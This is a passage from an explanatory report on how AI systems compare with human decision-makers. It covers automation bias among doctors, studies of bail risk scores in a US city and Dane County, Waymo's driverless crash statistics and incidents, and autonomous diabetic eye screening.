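A primary care study tested this with errors that the AI made by itself. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors in Madrid hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, chosen at random, the doctor saw live suggestions from a tool based on GPT-4o. In the other 120, the tool ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

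When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made a diagnosis that matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not see it. Because matches were common even among doctors who could not see the suggestion, much of the agreement probably came from misleading cases rather than trust in the tool. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +36.8), so the study is compatible with anything from no automation bias to a great deal of it.

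Overall, the tool seemed to help. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% without them. The doctor's first choice was correct in 56% and 51% of consultations respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors without suggestions also had no reference books or websites, which they would have in a real clinic. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the tool.

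Percentages for automation bias are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment about whether the figure was above 25% in 38 of 560 assessments. The paper reports this as a rate of about 7%, but the 560 include every case in which the AI was right. In the dermatology study, doctors gave 48 correct answers where the AI was wrong, and changed 17 of them to wrong answers after seeing its advice. That is 35% of the 48 but only 2.3% of all 736 answers, so by the pathology paper's measure the dermatologists were more resistant to wrong advice than the pathology experts.

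People can also trust an AI too little. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. By one standard measure the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. When this happens, a hospital pays for an accurate system but gets little benefit from it, and a count of accepted AI errors would not reveal that loss.

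### Training and changes to the display

The doctors in Pakistan made more errors with flawed advice despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether training made them less vulnerable. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar notice, credits AI training with a gain of 27.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy. The figure appears to come from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in which all 60 doctors had training. It could therefore measure the benefit of access to a model, but not of training.

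Another possible remedy is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between answering first and seeing the AI's answer first. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Source citations can even make matters worse. In the dermatology study, doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

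Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial of a more specific warning. Doctors see the model's average accuracy and a color-coded confidence signal for each case. If the signal is accurate, it could reduce both kinds of mistake, because doctors could accept the reliable answers and spend their time on the others. A high-confidence signal on a wrong answer could make doctors more likely to accept it.

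A simpler measure is to make it easy to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. A refund clerk who can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse has a similar incentive to approve.

### Longer use and real consequences

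Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and used written cases with a known right answer. The cases already included the patient's history, symptoms and test results, which suits a language model. In a clinic, a doctor has to work out what to ask and may never learn the true diagnosis. The simulated consultations were closer to clinical practice because the doctors had to question the patient, but no real patient could be harmed.

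Planted errors are also much more frequent than the errors a good system would make. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Reviewers may check less carefully when errors are rare, but a doctor responsible for a real patient may check more carefully than a volunteer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors whose consultations were prepared by a chatbot wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without one. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but similar notes can contain similar mistakes.

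Reviewers also change as they get used to a system. In a review of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate three effects:

- the immediate effect, which is the change when a person first receives the AI's help;
- the habituation effect, which is the further change after repeated use;
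- the skilling effect, which is the difference between a person who loses the AI after repeated use and one who never had it.

Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time without AI, 80% on the first day with it and 76% after a year. The immediate effect is +10 percentage points and the habituation effect is −4, so the total benefit after a year is 6 points. If the system then breaks down and the doctor is right only 66% of the time, compared with 70% for colleagues who never used it, the skilling effect is −4 points. Habituation could also be positive if doctors learn which of the AI's answers to distrust.

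Trials that switch the AI on and off between cases, like that of Cusacovich and colleagues, cannot separate these effects, because the doctor in an unassisted case may already have changed through using the AI in earlier ones. Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to use the AI throughout, some never to use it, and the rest to start or stop at different times. The people who stop would provide the evidence on skilling. A hospital would need this evidence if it expected its doctors to take over when the system fails.

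## Bail decisions in a natural experiment and a randomized trial

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision often takes only a few minutes. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

Two recent studies compared judges' bail decisions with those based on an algorithmic score alone, and they reached opposite conclusions. One found that the score would have outperformed about 90% of the judges in a large city. The other found that replacing the judge with a score in Dane County, Wisconsin, would have made decisions worse. Neither court ever let an algorithm decide alone, so both studies had to estimate what would have happened if it had.

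### The selective-labels problem

A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial and whether police would arrest them again only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the human decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or label. The doctors' experiments avoided this problem by using cases with known answers.

Suppose judges detain 200 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would have released 90 of the 200. The algorithm could be right about anywhere from none to all of those 90, depending on how they would have behaved if released. Released defendants with the same scores are not a reliable guide to that behavior, because judges may have acted on facts the score ignores. A judge may have released one man because his employer offered to drive him to court, and detained another with the same score because he had threatened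 a witness.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main finding. The city's algorithm, a simple points system based on factors such as age and previous convictions, recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges saw its recommendations but rejected 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The study therefore compares the algorithm alone with judges who already had its advice.

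The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. But some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. A judge who releases more people may see more misconduct without being worse at predicting it, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

To estimate the algorithm's results, they used the fact that the court's schedule assigned judges to defendants almost at random within each shift. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people. The method has three steps:

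1. Choose a cut-off score. If the algorithm released everyone at or below it, its misconduct rate would be the average for that whole group.
2. Estimate this average from the judges' results. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the group and 12% of those released commit misconduct. For a second judge the figures are 90% and 13%, and for a third they are 95% and 13.5%. A line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for the whole group.
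3. Repeat this for other cut-offs to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

On average, defendants' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also estimated that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

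The comparison with random release is sensitive to small errors in one estimate. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, and an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released. Since the judges released 83%, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct, and so that the judges were jailing the safer defendants. But if the estimate for all defendants were one standard error higher, at 15.7%, the figure for detained people would be about 15%, almost the same as for those released.

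The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. In one test, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases for everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm lowered misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points and outperformed an estimated 95% of judges.

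The other 10% of judges did better than the city's algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify these judges individually, so they compared a group of judges who were likely to be stronger with the rest. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information available to it in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Weaker judges gave more weight to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and less weight to warning signs that did predict misconduct. In a survey, stronger judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

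Stronger judges were also more likely to order drug and alcohol conditions, by 9.3 percentage points, and supervision, by 12.8 points. Some of their advantage may therefore come from helping defendants behave well rather than predicting who would. An algorithm that can only recommend release or detention would not reproduce that benefit, however accurate its predictions.

### The trial in Dane County

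*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score based on age and criminal history. A local formula turned the score into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to leave jail, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the paper describes the results as interim.

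The analysis considers two kinds of error. A needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. A missed crime is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Nobody can count all the needless bails, but the trial can show whether the score changes their number. Randomization makes the groups with and without the score similar, so each should contain about the same number of people who would not be arrested again on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to ten more of these people when the score is available, there should be about ten fewer needless bails.

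Seeing the score made no significant difference to either kind of error. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when it was available, but still departed from it in many cases, usually to be more lenient.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone. But researchers can calculate the score's recommendation for every defendant, which is enough to set limits on how it would have performed. Take 1,000 invented cases in which the judge and the score agree on 700. These cases don't affect the comparison, because both make the same errors in them. The other 300 are as follows:

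| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Cases | New arrest on a signature bond | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 100 | Unknown | Unknown |

In the first row, the judge missed 60 crimes and the score would have imposed 140 needless bails. In the second, if none of the 100 people would have committed a crime, the judge imposed 100 needless bails. If all of them would have, the score would have missed 100 crimes. Overall, the score would impose between 40 and 140 more needless bails than the judge, and would miss between 60 fewer and 40 more crimes. The total number of errors is uncertain because of the missing outcomes, but the score imposes more needless bails whatever those outcomes are.

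The results from the real data were similar. Using the score alone would have led to substantially more needless bail, with no clear difference in missed crimes. It would clearly have raised the total error rate for non-white arrestees, but the evidence of an increase was less decisive for all arrestees together.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked Llama 3, a language model, to make the same decisions, and it also imposed more needless bail than the judge. But Llama 3 is an old model and received only the information used to calculate the risk score, so the result is weak evidence of how a newer system with the full case file would perform.

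### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies is how strict the algorithms were. Dane County's score recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. A stricter system will usually impose more needless bail even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by matching the algorithm's release rate to each judge's. The Dane County comparison used the score's actual recommendations, so it doesn't show whether a more lenient cut-off would have outperformed the judge.

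The Dane County score may also have been less accurate. A summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other city had developed its algorithm for local use and updated it several times. Such risk scores are generally far from perfect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC, a standard measure of ranking accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one defendant who will commit misconduct and one who will not, a tool in this range gives the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

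The judges also worked in different conditions. In the city, they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. This gave them little chance to learn anything the report left out. The Dane County judge may have had better information or may have been more skilled. As in the laboratory experiments on people and AI, the value of keeping a person involved depends on how well that person decides.

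The choice of outcome probably matters less. The main Dane County results concern new arrests, while the city study also counted missed court dates, but Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern for new arrests alone.

Finally, the studies treated missing outcomes differently. Angelova and colleagues could give a single estimate because they assumed that the pattern among judges continued up to a release rate of 100%. If they had assumed only the best or worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Ben-Michael and colleagues needed no such assumption, but their method does not always show which system is better.

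### How the cost of errors changes the ranking

In the invented Dane County example, following the score would at best lead to 60 fewer missed crimes and 40 more needless bails than the judge's decisions. Even then, the judge is better if a needless bail is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that ratio, the answer depends on the unknown outcomes. In the real data, the threshold was 1.78. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not tell which was better below it, and the score was not clearly better than the judge at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

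Many people would put the weight below 1.78 because they consider a crime worse than a needless bail. But the calculation counts cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, even if they also offend after paying bail. Danser and colleagues estimated that bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. If about a quarter would be arrested again without it, cash bail prevents roughly one in five of the crimes it is meant to prevent. On that rough estimate, someone who considers a crime up to 2.8 times as bad as a needless bail should still prefer the judge.

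The harm from errors affects the city's results in a different way. The table applies the study's averages to 10,000 defendants and adds the option of releasing everyone.

| | Released and committed misconduct | Detained needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,320 | 1,550 |
| Algorithm at the same release rate | 1,120 | 1,350 |
| Release everyone | 1,470 | 0 |

The algorithm makes about 200 fewer errors of each kind than the judges, so it is better whatever weight we give each kind. The two reductions are equal because the release rate is the same for both, so each time the algorithm detains a risky person whom the judges would have released, it must also release someone they would have detained.

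When releasing everyone is included as an option, the ranking depends on how bad misconduct is relative to a needless detention. Releasing everyone does the least harm if misconduct is three times as bad, but the algorithm does if it is five times as bad, with the change at about 3.9 times. Better data on defendants would not determine the right weight for misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about the cut-off for a risk score, calling the choice a normative matter.

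The weights can also vary within a category, since a missed court date is less serious than a violent crime. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Recommendations and blame

Judges who worry about blame also have a reason to be too strict. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, because of the selective-labels problem.

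Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that may have reduced this worry. Court staff could already tell judges whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group.

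Relative to that group, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%. Part of the increase could have come from the law's separate requirement that judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. After adjusting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offenses who had no risk factors. Judges would have learned little about these people from the risk level.

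Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can say that the release followed official advice. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature, or found it easier to agree than to give the short reason that the law required for an override. The study also doesn't show whether the additional lenient decisions were more accurate.

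If blame does influence judges, they don't override the algorithm only to correct its errors. Blame could also help explain another finding from the city. After weaker judges heard a case in which a released defendant was newly charged with a serious violent crime, their release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, but Albright points out that fear of public criticism could have the same effect.

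An algorithm deciding alone would not become stricter after a shocking case unless someone changed its cut-off. But the officials who set the cut-off may face the same public pressure as judges, and each change would affect every defendant with a score near it. In Kentucky, the legislature's recommendation covered defendants who scored below 14 points, about 90% of the total. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing.

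## Crash records of driverless cars

Unlike the bail algorithms, driverless cars already make their own decisions. Their errors are also easier to observe, because a collision is visible no matter who was driving. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet and runs driverless taxis in American cities, has the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with no human driver inside.

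### Waymo's own figures

On its Safety Impact hub, Waymo compares its driverless cars with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The newest release, announced in September 2026, reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82% fewer with any injury. It also reports that 55 serious crashes were avoided, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 (55 divided by 0.948).

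| Crashes with | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals, calculated from these counts, allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the expected numbers as exact.

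The 95% reduction is based on only three serious crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report by publication, so the count could rise later. With six serious crashes, the reduction would be 90%.

Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes through December 2025 and a 94% reduction through March 2026, by which point its cars had driven 220.6 million miles. Both figures are consistent with the same three crashes, so the percentage seems to have risen because the cars drove another 100 million miles without a fourth. This is weak evidence that the software improved, because at the earlier rate there was about a one-in-six chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

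Results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet that crashed at the same rate as those drivers would still have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo calculates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in state databases of police reports by state estimates of the miles people drive. It counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison for either city.

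The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human-driven cars collide, both must count, because Waymo's rate includes every collision that involves one of its cars. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first number makes human drivers look much safer than they are.

The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo waiting at a red light, it counts as a Waymo crash, and an injury to anyone involved counts. The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or it was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

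Differences in crash reporting are harder to adjust for. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report many crashes that a person would never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes between ordinary drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 700, and the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%.

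Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or crashes in which an airbag deployed, so its figures may understate its advantage. It no longer compares its rate of minor-damage crashes with that of human drivers. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), a federal rule change in June 2025 required reports of some minor crashes but not others, and no data on human drivers follow the same rule.

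The adjustments also do not account for some differences. For example, human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

### Whether the record can settle the death rate

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Estimating its actual rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

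Waymo has nearly reached the first of these distances. By June 2026, at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars. One died in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit vehicles stopped at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on legal claims. The other died in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* includes a copy of the federal report, which records a fatal collision between a motorcycle and a Waymo turning right. According to Waymo, its car, also empty, had yielded to a pedestrian when the motorcyclist hit it from behind, and another car then struck him and drove off (Boing Boing, 2025).

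Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but both crashes count because the comparison ignores fault. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for American drivers since 2014 between about 1.1 and 1.4, which is well inside that interval.

The national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo did little or none of this driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a closer benchmark. In the urban areas it covers, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the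 same crash rate would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

The crash record so far can't show whether driverless cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. It is compatible with anything from a 96% lower rate to a 20% higher one. Waymo also says its cars have driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

More driving will narrow the range, but slowly. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so 8.8 billion miles would take more than forty years at that rate. The hub also combines results from every version of the software, so by the time there was enough evidence, most of it would come from versions no longer in use.

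### Studies by insurers and outside researchers

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. Reviewers can find flaws in a method, but outside researchers provide a stronger check. Teoh and colleagues examined the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024. After they removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases that weren't crashes, 736 crashes from all operators remained. For each one, at least two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that 22% definitely or possibly would have been reported.

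Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues' figures give a 76% reduction in injury crashes, compared with 90% on Waymo's hub. The human drivers in their comparison came from the whole urban area and had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for the city is about five times as high. This seems to be mostly because it concentrates on the busiest districts and adds unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark probably better reflects the streets its cars use, but it depends on more modelling.

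Insurance claims offer a way to check safety without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarizes studies of third-party liability claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These claims come closer to measuring responsibility than crash counts do. Swiss Re is a separate company, but the research was not fully independent because Waymo took part in it.

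Most of the improvement is in crashes that a driver can avoid. On Waymo's hub, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, with 88 compared with an expected 169. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often, though this difference could be due to chance. Abrupt braking by Waymo cars may cause some rear-end crashes, but they still haven't been hit from behind more often than human drivers.

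### Other operators

Other driverless cars may not be as safe as Waymo's. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other operators publish little or none, so the IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for them. Without mileage, crash reports show only what kinds of crashes a company has.

Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to police. Teoh and colleagues judged that its car was or might have been the main cause in 22% of these, compared with 16% for Waymo. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's. But most of Cruise's crashes were on slow streets in San Francisco, so part of the difference may reflect where it drove.

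Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. For all operators combined, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. Excluding Waymo, the dominant operator, the figure was 14, with an interval from 0 to 45. This suggests that other companies' cars also seldom ran into traffic ahead, but a fleet could have an ordinary mix of crashes and still crash too often.

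### Objections to the comparison

Quartz lists two common objections to Waymo's results: much of the data comes from the company or its partners, and the cars drive on urban roads mapped in advance. In response to the first, Waymo says that federal rules require the crash reports, that NHTSA can investigate omissions, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The mileage is harder to check, and even Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's figures. But Waymo's injury rate would reach the human level only if it had driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims.

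Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the coded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Jang therefore used the coded data for the rear-end comparison. Relying on the operators' wording could make their cars look less responsible than they were.

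Waymo compares its cars' crashes with human crashes in the same areas and on the same types of road, so covering only mapped urban roads doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does limit where the result applies. None of the five areas has much snow, and the hub leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. A low crash rate on the surface streets of Phoenix is little evidence of how safe the cars would be on a mountain road in winter.

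Critics also ask whether a car is autonomous if it can call a person for help. Waymo says that its remote assistants provide information in unusual situations and that an independent audit found the program consistent with industry practice. But a car that waits for an answer before moving has a human in the loop for that decision. The crash rates reflect the software and its assistants together, so they can't show how safe the cars would be without that help.

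The benchmark is an average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. As Teoh and colleagues note, it measures how people actually drive, not how well they could. Waymo says it uses this average because it wants to measure its effect on present-day roads, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unavailable. The average is a good benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi, or for laws that require better than average driving. To match Waymo, a careful driver would need less than a fifth of the average number of injury crashes.

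About half of the Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside, which makes injuries less likely. Jang found an injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones, and attributed about 42% of this gap to empty cars. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This argument is persuasive because empty cars can explain fewer injuries per crash but not fewer crashes.

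Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add too much traffic. At the injury-crash rates reported on Waymo's hub, the total number of such crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that whole cities have not become safer. Traffic injuries in San Francisco rose slightly, from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. But human drivers covered more than 4,000 times as many miles as Waymo in the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied. Even if a driverless fleet of that size had no crashes, it could not have noticeably changed citywide totals.

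### Failures that the averages hide

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven past school buses stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. NHTSA documented cases in Atlanta and Austin, and Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. The company reported no collisions, so these violations did not raise its crash rate, although each put children at risk.

The recall may not have solved the problem. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025, but NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after that date. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, also reports the inquiry. Every car runs the same software, so an incomplete repair can leave the fault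 in the whole fleet.

In at least one case, a human assistant made the wrong decision for a driverless car. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarizes preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. In the simple model of review, the human turned a right decision into a wrong one. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but nobody has a rate of such violations by human drivers to compare with the fleet's.

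Eleven days later, a Waymo struck a 9-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked but could not avoid her. She reported minor injuries. The company says its car slowed to 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, as Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*.

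That claim, if correct, shows that the car braked well, but not that 17 mph was a sensible speed. According to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars were nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car should have been more cautious in those surroundings. A careful human might have slowed down before seeing the child, and a model that starts both drivers at the same speed leaves out that possibility.

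A fleet can also fail by stopping in traffic. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo cars stood motionless at intersections. According to a press report by Thubron, their software treated the dark traffic lights as four-way stops, which is the standard procedure. Human drivers also get stuck in power cuts, but they don't all depend on the same software. A stationary car may delay an ambulance even if it injures nobody. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, lists disruption to emergency services among the harms.

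Another shared fault appeared in construction zones. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June 2026 recall after several Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. An average crash rate did not show how the cars would behave at such sites.

The most serious case occurred in San Francisco in 2023, when another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Teoh and colleagues report from NHTSA's records that the Cruise car then dragged her and probably injured her further. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Techyes (2023). A human driver would probably have stopped and got out to look.

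Cruise had video of the crash, but regulators alleged that the company withheld footage of the dragging. In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report that omitted the dragging. Waymo also supplies the crash reports used to judge it, although a crash with injuries on a city street usually also leaves witnesses and a police file.

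## Medical decisions made without a clinician

Most medical AI advises a clinician, but a few systems decide alone, usually on one narrow question, such as whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. AI has done well at eye screening and at identifying normal chest X-rays, but none of the systems tested in a recent study could reliably sort patients' messages. In Utah, a company hopes to use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor, but it must first complete a stage in which doctors check every renewal.

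### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes and can cause blindness. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026), systematic screening prevents 95% of the vision loss, but many patients are never screened. Eye specialists are scarce, some doctors don't refer their patients, and some patients don't go.

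In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any medical specialty to make a diagnosis by itself. A medical assistant photographs the patient's retinas in an ordinary clinic, and the software reports whether it has found disease that needs a specialist, without a physician checking the photographs first. If it finds none, the patient returns for new photographs in a year. Otherwise, the patient gets a referral.

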